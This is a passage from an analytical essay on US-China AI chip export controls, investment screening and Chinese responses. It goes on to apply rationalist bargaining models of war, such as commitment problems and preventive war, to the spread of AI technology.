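Chinese companies can use chips without bringing them into China. American export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and for years BIS did not treat renting a computer over the internet as an export. Chinese developers could therefore train models in Malaysian or Singaporean data centres on chips that Nvidia could not sell them. At Huang's hearing, Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, cited reports that they were doing so in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking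 Committee*).

In November 2026, BIS issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule does not regulate the renting of computing power directly. It applies even if the data centre's owner decides to serve Chinese customers long after the chips arrive.

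BIS set the threshold for significant computing at a total TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200 chips. At 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A data centre's owner cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several sites that operate as one. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

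The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It took effect on 19 November. The public comment period runs until January, and Morrison Foerster expects companies will want to use it to challenge the threshold and the method of adding sites together.

The November rule is hard to reconcile with the H200 licences, because it restricted the use abroad of chips that Washington had already allowed Chinese companies to buy. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes allowances of up to 100,000 chips for each approved Chinese company, with Beijing requiring most of the chips to stay outside the mainland. A data centre holding that many H200s for one of these companies would exceed the new threshold about 130 times over.

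The rule will be hard to enforce against customers who hide their ownership, because it is much harder for a cloud company to find out who controls a Singaporean start-up that rents chips than to count the chips in a building.

### Which country loses more

The controls have cost American companies sales. In the year to January 2025, China, including Hong Kong, accounted for about $17 billion, or 13 percent, of Nvidia's revenue. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

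*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, provides the broadest estimate, covering American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. The suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 percent relative to market-based predictions, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell. They also cut ties with Chinese customers not covered by the controls, and the study found no sign that they had replaced the lost business in the United States or friendly countries. The data end before the AI boom of 2024 to 2026. Nvidia has since sold nearly everything it can make, so a chip it cannot sell to a Chinese company may go to another customer.

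China can also disrupt foreign industry with its own export controls. Its exports of rare-earth magnets fell by about three-quarters within two months of its April 2025 controls on rare earths, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it was short of magnets. In October 2025 China announced much wider rules, under which foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the goods' value. The rules copied the American practice of claiming authority over foreign products that depend on American technology.

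After the two governments bargained, China suspended the October rules for a year in November 2025, and the United States did the same with a rule that would have extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted ones. Washington gave up part of its controls to keep getting magnets from China, so the assumption that China loses more was clearly unreliable. The American position should improve as new mines and factories open. In July 2025 the Pentagon invested $400 million in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years.

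### China's draft controls on AI technologies

China began restricting exports of software knowledge years before it had leading AI models. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled technologies, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters.

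AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and companies exporting open-source technology would get a simpler licence. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

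The exemptions suit Chinese companies, which rely on open models to win customers abroad. The draft matters most for unpublished work. If a Chinese laboratory developed a model with unusual military value, Beijing would have a legal basis for blocking its export.

The United States restricts chip exports but has moved away from controlling AI models, while China proposes to restrict some of them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have put export controls on the weights of some of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule formally removed the category for model weights.

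### Screening investment in both directions

An investor can acquire knowledge that an export control does not cover, so both governments also screen investments. In 2018 Congress let the American screening committee, which had mostly reviewed takeovers, also review minority stakes in companies with sensitive technology. Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from a peak of about $46 billion in 2016 to about $5 billion in 2018. Beijing had also restricted money leaving China during that period, so American screening was only one cause of the fall.

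Since January 2025 the United States has also limited American investment in Chinese companies that work on chips, quantum technology and AI. Experienced American investors can provide contacts, management advice and help with hiring as well as money, which is not scarce in China. The rules ban investment in companies developing a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or any model for military use, and require investors to report deals involving models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law and extended it to more technologies.

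Compute thresholds are less reliable if algorithms are improving quickly, because a model below the threshold may be as capable as last year's models above it. IT之家 reports that Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵ rather than 10²⁶ as the threshold for regulating large developers in the United States, and that McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do as well as how much computing went into them.

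China has screened foreign investments for national security under formal rules since 2021. It can also block deals between foreign companies that do business in China. The American chip designer Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch company NXP in 2018 because Chinese competition officials never approved it. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore, broke China's technology export rules. An American investor can now face objections from both governments to the same kind of deal.

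### How Chinese companies have responded

Huawei, which the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2019, is the best-documented case. Its revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, largely because it could no longer get advanced chips for its phones. But it kept increasing its research budget, from 102 billion yuan in 2018 to 180 billion in 2024. In 2023 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said the company had replaced more than 13,000 components with Chinese ones and redesigned 4,000 circuit boards in three years. Few other companies could have afforded this much research and redesign.

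Evidence on ordinary companies is less encouraging for China. In *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used patents to measure how far the two countries' research had separated in each field. Greater separation was associated with more Chinese patents but lower productivity and company valuations. We would expect this if engineers were spending their time inventing substitutes for things their companies used to buy. The study cannot show that separation caused the extra patents, and Chinese subsidies for patenting may have inflated the number.

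When China imposed its own restrictions by cutting rare-earth exports in 2010, foreign companies that relied on rare earths developed technology to use less of them. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025), by Laura Alfaro and colleagues, found that innovation and exports grew outside China in industries that used a lot of rare earths. But foreign companies did not learn to produce rare earths cheaply themselves, and China still dominates the production of rare-earth magnets.

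### Buying time or changing how China acquires chips

Supporters of controls argue that a temporary lead is worth having. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the National Security Adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible". Supporters expect China to make its own advanced chips eventually, but they argue that American laboratories and armed forces can use the lead until then.

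Critics reply that controls push China to make or take technology it would otherwise buy. When Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips, they had little reason to risk using Huawei's. The controls gave Huawei customers, whose money and complaints help it improve. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure" in 2025 for this reason, though his company also stood to gain from selling chips to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine using some parts from older ASML machines. It had not yet produced a working chip. The project combines hiring, buying and copying, and Chinese officials would have had less reason to fund it if ASML had been free to sell the finished machine to China.

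Both sides could be right about different years. Suppose China would get a million foreign chips a year under open trade and 300,000 under controls. Suppose also that Chinese factories make 200,000 chips in the first year, and that their output then grows by 40 percent a year under open trade and 80 percent under controls, because controls guarantee them customers. China would get fewer chips under controls in each of the first four years and more from the fifth, and its total would be higher by the end of the sixth. These numbers are invented, and a growth rate of 60 percent under controls would delay the change by years. The result depends on how much controls speed up the growth of Chinese output, which nobody has measured well.

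The main difficulty is that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and the next year adopted a plan to make far more of its own chips. The fund's third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two rounds together. American controls probably encouraged this increase, but chips had also become much more important to everyone by then. *Arguments Over Innovation Capacity Miss How Much the US and China Are Intertwined* (Summers and Kwok, 2018) argues that innovation depends on networks that cross borders and that fully home-grown innovation is impossible. Huawei's shortages are consistent with this, but its progress suggests that a large country can replace more of the network than Summers and Kwok expected.

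Data on individual chipmaking tools would help researchers decide between the two views. If controls speed up Chinese development, Chinese toolmakers should have gained ground faster after 2022 in the types of equipment that BIS, Japan and the Netherlands restricted than in similar types they left alone. If controls only delay China, Chinese toolmakers' progress in both types should have followed earlier trends, and Chinese chipmakers should have produced less wherever they lost foreign tools. Researchers would need tool sales by type and year, and the share of working chips on each production line, which Chinese companies keep secret. Beijing has also begun to require chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers, which will make the effect of foreign controls harder to isolate.

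The chips that Chinese AI companies buy when they can choose freely would be equally informative. If they went back to Nvidia as soon as Washington allowed it, that would mean Huawei's position depends on continued protection. If they stayed with Huawei, the controls would have helped create a lasting competitor. The H200 licences could have tested this, but Beijing limited imports before most companies could choose.

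## How the spread of technology shifts power and the risk of war

Theft, open models and chip controls can change how fast one country gains strength relative to another. A power shift is a change in what each state could expect to win by fighting. It matters even if nobody fights, because a state that would do better in a war can demand more in peacetime. For example, if China's chances in a war over Taiwan improved, Beijing could press harder for concessions there.

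A power shift need not lead to war. War is so destructive that two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why even rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, or one may be unable to make a believable promise to keep the deal.

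A rising state has trouble credibly promising to leave the present division of territory or influence alone after it becomes stronger. Both sides might prefer such a deal to war, but no court or police force can hold the rising state to its word, and once it is stronger it will do better by demanding more. Its rival can foresee this and may decide to fight while the odds are still good. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

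According to Fearon, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack. In 1914, for instance, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Fearon thinks this worry made them more willing to risk war but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a stake worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a region. Each values a share next period at 0.9 times the same share now (the discount factor), so holding the whole stake forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. The winner of a war gets the whole stake from then on, and the declining rival suffers a one-time loss of *c* from fighting. In each period, the rising state offers its rival just enough to avoid war, if it can. Both know the odds of victory and how they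 will change.

The rival's chance of victory is 0.70 now and will be 0.65 from the next period on. Fighting now is worth 0.70 × 10 − *c*, or 7 − *c*. If the rival waits, the most it can get this period is the whole stake, 1. After that, the rising state will offer it only as much as a war would then be worth, 0.65 × 10 − *c*, or 6.5 − *c*. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (6.5 − *c*), or 6.85 − 0.9*c*. The rival prefers war if 7 − *c* is greater than 6.85 − 0.9*c*, or if *c* is less than 1.5.

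If the rival's chance of victory instead falls by only 0.02, to 0.68, waiting can be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (6.8 − *c*), or 7.12 − 0.9*c*. This is more than 7 − *c* however small *c* is. The rising state can keep the peace by offering at least 0.88 − 0.1*c* in the first period, which is less than the maximum of 1. If the rival's chance keeps falling by 0.02 a period, the necessary offer keeps shrinking, so the rival never prefers war. After three periods its chance is 0.64, lower than the 0.65 that led to war in the first case, so the speed of the decline matters more here than its size.

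In the first case, both sides do worse by fighting than by sharing the stake. If war takes 1 from each side, fighting is worth 6 to the rival and 2 to the rising state. A permanent split that gave the rival 0.65 of the stake and the rising state 0.35 would be worth 6.5 and 3.5. But from the second period the rising state could push the rival's share down to 0.55, so the rival has no reason to believe the split would last.

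These results depend on the assumptions that the rising state makes all the offers, that a war settles everything and that the rising state cannot give away any of its new strength. The last assumption is sometimes false. Fearon notes that when European states gained territory, they sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A country about to pull ahead in AI could similarly share access to its best model or accept a limit on its data centres.

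*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the same condition explains several kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power over one period is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In a version of the model where war destroys a fraction *d* of the stake and both states care a great deal about the future, war follows when the shift in the odds of winning exceeds *d*/(1 − *d*). If a war would destroy 10 percent of the stake, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy 30 percent, the shift must be about 43 points, and at 50 percent or more no shift is large enough.

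### Uncertain arrivals and hidden programmes

States rarely know when a rival will get a new technology. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model a leader that has the technology and a follower that has a probability λ of getting it in each period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the leader attacks if

*m* − *a* + 9λ(*m* − *s*) > 1 + 9λ(*a* + *b*)

where *m* is the leader's chance of victory while only it has the technology, *s* is its chance once both have it, and *a* and *b* are the two sides' costs of war, which they pay in every period after it starts. If *m* is 0.8, *s* is 0.5 and each side's cost is 0.05, the leader attacks only if λ is above about 0.14. If the technology would lower the leader's chance by less than the combined costs of war, here 0.1, it never attacks, however soon the follower will catch up.

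If λ rises over time, the leader has reason to put off a costly war until the follower is close to success, but the follower may succeed earlier than expected. In June 1946 President Truman wrote a private note about dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin, but the United States did not attack before the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Bas and Coe attribute this partly to a mistaken belief that the Soviets would need much longer. Other historians emphasise moral doubts and a lack of military readiness.

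Bas and Coe find wars that fit their model. After European traders brought muskets to New Zealand in the early nineteenth century, Māori tribes with muskets attacked tribes without them, partly, in Bas and Coe's view, to keep those tribes from getting muskets too. In the model, war can also break out before either side has the technology. Bas and Coe apply this to the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours, arguing that Israel's nuclear programme gave Egypt a reason to fight, though historians dispute that account.

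In this model, the follower benefits from hiding its progress, because a leader that could see it would know when to attack. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows how secrecy can also cause war. The threat of a preventive attack deters a state from making military investments that would shift power sharply when its rivals can see them. If the investments are hidden, the state may try to finish a weapon before its rivals find out, and they may attack on suspicion alone. The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits this pattern, since the banned weapons programmes that the United States cited turned out not to exist.

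In Bas and Coe's model, the leader knows that the follower has a programme and is unsure only how far it has progressed. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a rival may not know whether a programme exists. Washington and Beijing know about each other's work on AI, so Bas and Coe's model fits AI in general better, while Debs and Monteiro's fits an undisclosed military AI model or a stock of cyber exploits.

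### How the acquisition mode could change the danger

How the follower gets the technology makes no difference in any of these models. The predictions in the table come from combining the models with the three acquisition modes. These predictions do not appear in any source, and nobody has tested them.

| | Speed of the power shift | What the rival can see | Can the rival reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
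| Taking | Sudden, if the recipient can use what it took at once | Little, until someone discovers the theft | Rarely |
| Transacting | Set by deliveries and training | Contracts, shipments and visits | Partly, by stopping supplies |
| Making | Usually gradual | Papers, tests and factories | Rarely, except by denying parts and machines |

Taking should be the most dangerous mode, because it can compress several years of decline into one. In the worked example, a fall of 0.06 in the rival's chance of victory is safe if spread over three periods but can cause war if it happens in one. Discovering a theft could also convince the leader that the follower is much closer than it had thought, which in Bas and Coe's model is a sudden rise in λ. However, the J-20 shows that turning stolen designs for complex hardware into a weapon may take decades. The prediction therefore fits exploits and model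 weights much better than stealth fighters.

Transacting should be safer because the supplier's government can usually see what the recipient is getting and can stop a sale instead of starting a war. The H200 licences, for example, let Washington set limits for each Chinese buyer. But cutting off supplies can also shift power. In 1941 Japan got about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. After Washington cut it off that summer, Japanese leaders knew that their navy would weaken as its stocks ran down, and they attacked in December. A buyer may therefore feel more exposed when the supplier can reverse a technology sale, even if the supplier feels safer. Releasing an open-weight model avoids this danger, since nobody can take the model back.

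When a state makes a technology itself, power usually shifts slowly, which gives the two states time to adjust their bargain. The shift also lasts, because an embargo cannot remove what engineers have learned. Bas and Coe find that durable shifts make war more likely, so this durability partly offsets the benefit of slowness. The shift could also become sudden if AI systems took over much of the research that produces better AI.

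### Nuclear deterrence and other objections

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons that could survive a first attack, and a war between them could destroy far more than half of what they were fighting over. Under Powell's condition, no shift in power could make a war that destructive worthwhile. Even a small nuclear risk may be enough to restrain them. In 1963 and 1964, before China's first bomb test, American officials considered attacking its nuclear sites and decided against it. China could not have struck back at American cities at the time. The Pentagon estimates that it now has more than 600 warheads.

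China's economic rise also took place without a war between great powers. Its share of world output, at market prices, grew from less than 2 percent in 1990 to about 17 percent in 2023. The absence of war is consistent with the claim that gradual shifts in power are safe, but nuclear deterrence explains it just as well.

Deterrence is less effective against smaller attacks. A government that would never risk nuclear war might still sabotage a data centre or a chip factory, as foreign agencies sabotaged Iran's centrifuges. Bas and Coe leave limited attacks out of their model but argue that states would launch them for the same reasons as preventive wars, if they harmed the attacker less than war would. The commitment problem may therefore explain sabotage and embargoes between nuclear powers better than it explains war. Both sabotage and embargoes could still escalate.

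New technology could also weaken deterrence. If AI and better sensors let one country find the other's missile submarines and mobile launchers, it might hope to destroy most of them before they could fire. It would then expect to lose less in a war, and Powell's condition would no longer rule out war. There is no public evidence that either country is close to being able to do this, and the threatened country could respond with decoys or more launchers.

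Uncertainty about the size of future shifts in power also weakens the prediction of war. In the standard models, states know how power will change. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead has them estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. This seems especially relevant to AI, since nobody knows how much a better language model would add to a state's military power.

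A declining state may also have better choices than war or passivity. *Hedging for Better Bets* models one of them, limited containment, which gives a hostile rising state less reason to fake cooperation. If the rising state cooperates anyway, the declining state learns something about its intentions and may decide not to fight, even when the power shift is large. American export controls might work this way, but only if Washington would ease them in response to Chinese cooperation and Beijing believed it would.

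### Whether a small AI lead could be decisive

All these arguments assume that a new technology changes the odds of victory, which is hard to show for AI. According to Horowitz (2018) in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, whether the first military to adopt AI would gain a lasting advantage depends on how fast AI spreads. If it spreads quickly through commercial firms, Horowitz expects a competition like the one over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century, in which it is hard to stay ahead. Otherwise, the first military to adopt it should keep its advantage for longer.

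Horowitz wrote about narrow AI systems, each built for one task, and judged that no use of AI had yet changed how militaries fight. Since then, general-purpose models have spread much faster than armed forces have learned to use them. This suggests that a first-mover advantage is more likely to come from integrating AI into a military than from having the best model.

People who expect a small lead to be decisive are usually thinking about much more capable AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed people at a broad range of tasks, and superintelligence would far surpass people. They usually reason that AI will speed up AI research, so a lead of a few months will become an enormous lead in capability. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive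 war before one state develops it.

If AI progress became ten times as fast and Chinese models still trailed by about seven months, the American lead would equal nearly six years of progress at today's rate. But Chinese laboratories would reach the same level about seven months later. The lead would therefore be decisive only if the United States could use it within those months to do something lasting, such as disabling China's nuclear forces or stopping its AI programme.

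Those who expect rivals to catch up quickly doubt that this is possible. Published methods, open models and distillation could shorten the lag, and even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, tests and trained crews. Ding's research on wide use supports this view. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, describes AI competition as five separate races, only one of which is the race to develop AGI. Others include turning AI into military power and adopting it throughout the economy, so a country could win the race to AGI and lose the others.

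Whether a short lead is decisive depends mainly on how much of this slow physical work advanced AI could speed up or avoid. A cyberattack needs no factory, so a short lead is more likely to be decisive in cyber conflict than in shipbuilding. But a country that fears such an attack can disconnect its most important systems and keep people in control of them.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and think preventive war over AGI is unlikely. They consider a state relatively more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. One probable reason is that a state with AGI knows what it stands to lose, while rivals that don't yet have it can only guess. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues,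 2025) considers whether the ambiguous period before AGI or the race itself is more dangerous.

### Threatening sabotage to prevent a monopoly

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call this "mutually assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses the proposal and its implications for policy.

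In Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of preventive action keeps the peace when rivals can see an investment that would shift power. For AI, each government would therefore need to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeded. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what it is training. A government that can't tell whether a project is dangerous may sabotage a harmless one or miss a dangerous one. A state that expects sabotage also has more reason to hide its work, which makes both mistakes more likely.

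The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. RAND similarly proposes an "AGI Rideout" strategy, which aims to make the AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, rather than to win the AI race or slow it down. A state that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first, so resilience does not depend on detecting secret projects.

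### Why defensive measures look threatening

Governments compete over technology even when they expect no sudden shift in power. A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that the dilemma is worse when outsiders have trouble telling a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Other scholars attribute this difficulty to the technology itself. Kot argues that it also depends on how far private firms must serve the state in the country that owns the technology, and how closely that country's civilian and military industries are connected.

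Kot tests this by tracing China's political economy and American export controls since the 1990s. For much of that time, Washington approved dual-use exports for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen China's military. As the Chinese state drew companies and the armed forces closer together, American officials found it harder to trust a buyer's stated purpose. They put more Chinese companies on a trade blacklist and, in October 2022, restricted exports of advanced chips to all of China. One chip expert told the New York Times that such rules would have seemed like an act of war five years earlier.

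This explains why Washington stopped relying on buyers' promises about how they would use American products. It is weaker evidence that China's political economy caused the change, because China was also becoming much more powerful at the time, which alone could have led to stricter controls. Kot acknowledges that relying on a single case limits how widely the argument applies. American companies also work closely with the Pentagon, so Chinese officials have similar reasons to doubt that American AI is civilian.

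In Fearon's model of the commitment problem, two states may fight even though they understand each other's aims perfectly. Better information about Chinese AI companies could therefore ease Kot's security dilemma without solving the commitment problem.

Other countries' reactions also affect how far power shifts. *China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior* (Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira, 2024) applies the political scientist Stephen Walt's theory that states form coalitions against threats rather than power alone. Walt measures a threat by a state's total resources, proximity, offensive capabilities and apparent intentions. Papageorgiou and colleagues argue that proximity matters much less for emerging technologies. They assess the other three factors by China's progress in AI, quantum computing and big data, its military-civil fusion, and its covert operations such as espionage and cyberattacks.

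Papageorgiou and colleagues then look at how Western states responded between 2017 and 2023, with measures including bans on Chinese companies such as Huawei, export controls and closer cooperation that excluded China. They call this "gradual balancing" because the measures differed in strength and built up over time.

The evidence shows that a coalition was forming, but it does not clearly show why. Papageorgiou and colleagues count following American recommendations as a form of balancing, so they treat a government that banned Huawei to please Washington the same as one that banned it out of fear of Beijing. They present their study as a first check of whether the theory is plausible.

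Balancing can offset a power shift if allies add strength as fast as the rival gains it, but it can also create one. When the Netherlands and Japan joined the controls on chipmaking machines, they weakened China's future position, and Chinese leaders could see this as a reason to act sooner.

### How new technology could make crises worse

A crisis can lead to war even if power is stable, because governments misjudge each other. Suppose one side puts its chance of victory at 0.6 and the other puts its own at 0.7. Together these exceed 1 by 0.3. If that excess is greater than the combined costs of war, measured as a share of the stake, no division of the stake will satisfy both sides.

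Fearon gives the example of Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but it could not correct Russia's mistake. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply claimed to be stronger than they thought, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped them defeat the attack.

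Cyber weapons make the same difficulty worse, since an exploit loses its value once an opponent has seen it. AI adds the opposite risk, because benchmark scores are public but are weak evidence of how a system will perform in battle. Leaders could overrate their own AI as easily as their rival's. A crisis may do little to correct such errors, since Fearon knows of no clear case in which leaders became less confident of their own military chances because an opponent stood firm.

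Faster decisions make mistakes harder to catch. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. He might have had less chance to question the warning if an automated system had passed it on as certain, or if commanders had feared losing their communications within minutes.

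An advantage from striking first also raises the risk of war. If attacking first would raise a state's chance of victory from 0.4 to 0.6, and the combined costs of war are below 0.2 of the stake, one side will always prefer to attack. Powell treats this as another kind of power shift, because a state that waits gives the advantage to its rival. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare, but smaller first-strike advantages still narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept. A cyberattack that blinds radars for an hour could create a first-strike advantage, especially if the attacker expects to lose its access soon.

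Cyberattacks are particularly hard to attribute. In 2018 Russian hackers disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software designed to look North Korean. The spread of tools makes code even weaker evidence of who is responsible, because Chinese groups have used American exploits and criminals can run the same open models as governments. A state might therefore retaliate against the wrong country. Even if it identifies the intruder correctly, it may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack. If American officials found Chinese hackers in a missile-warning network during a crisis over Taiwan, they might have to assume the hackers were preparing an attack.

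Some of these technologies can help keep a crisis from escalating. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk in 2019, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Uncertainty about who carried out a cyberattack can likewise give a government time to investigate, or an excuse not to respond. But leaders may take more risks with drones because losing one does not kill a pilot.

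### When both sides have the technology

The spread of technology may reduce the risk of war once it has evened out capabilities. In Bas and Coe's model, there is no war after both states have the new technology, because neither expects a further shift and they can agree on a settlement that reflects the new balance of power. This peace depends on the balance being stable, so a stable but unequal balance would also be peaceful in the model. The danger of war arises while the follower is catching up.

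AI may never reach such a settled state, since a better model appears every few months. But many small shifts in power are less dangerous than one large one. If a rival can match each new model before the leader's armed forces have learned to use it, the leader never gets far ahead on the battlefield. Published research and open-weight models could therefore help stabilise the rivalry. But they also give the technology to terrorists and criminals, whom the balance of power between states does not restrain.

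When both sides acquire a weapon, it can also shift from favouring attackers to favouring defenders. Horowitz points out that the machine gun helped attackers when only they had it, but that trench warfare in the First World War became a stalemate partly because both sides had it. Cheap drones have had a similar effect in Ukraine, where each side can see and hit troops who gather for an attack. If China and Taiwan both had large numbers of drones, an invasion fleet might be more vulnerable than the defenders. But a stalemate deters war only if leaders expect it beforehand, and in 1914 many expected a short war.

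Even if the spread of technology stabilises relations between the great powers, it may cause wars elsewhere. Bas and Coe suggest that competition between major powers can unintentionally cause such wars, because new weapons reach their customers and allies at different times. Azerbaijan's imported drones, for example, helped it defeat an Armenian army that had held disputed territory for decades.
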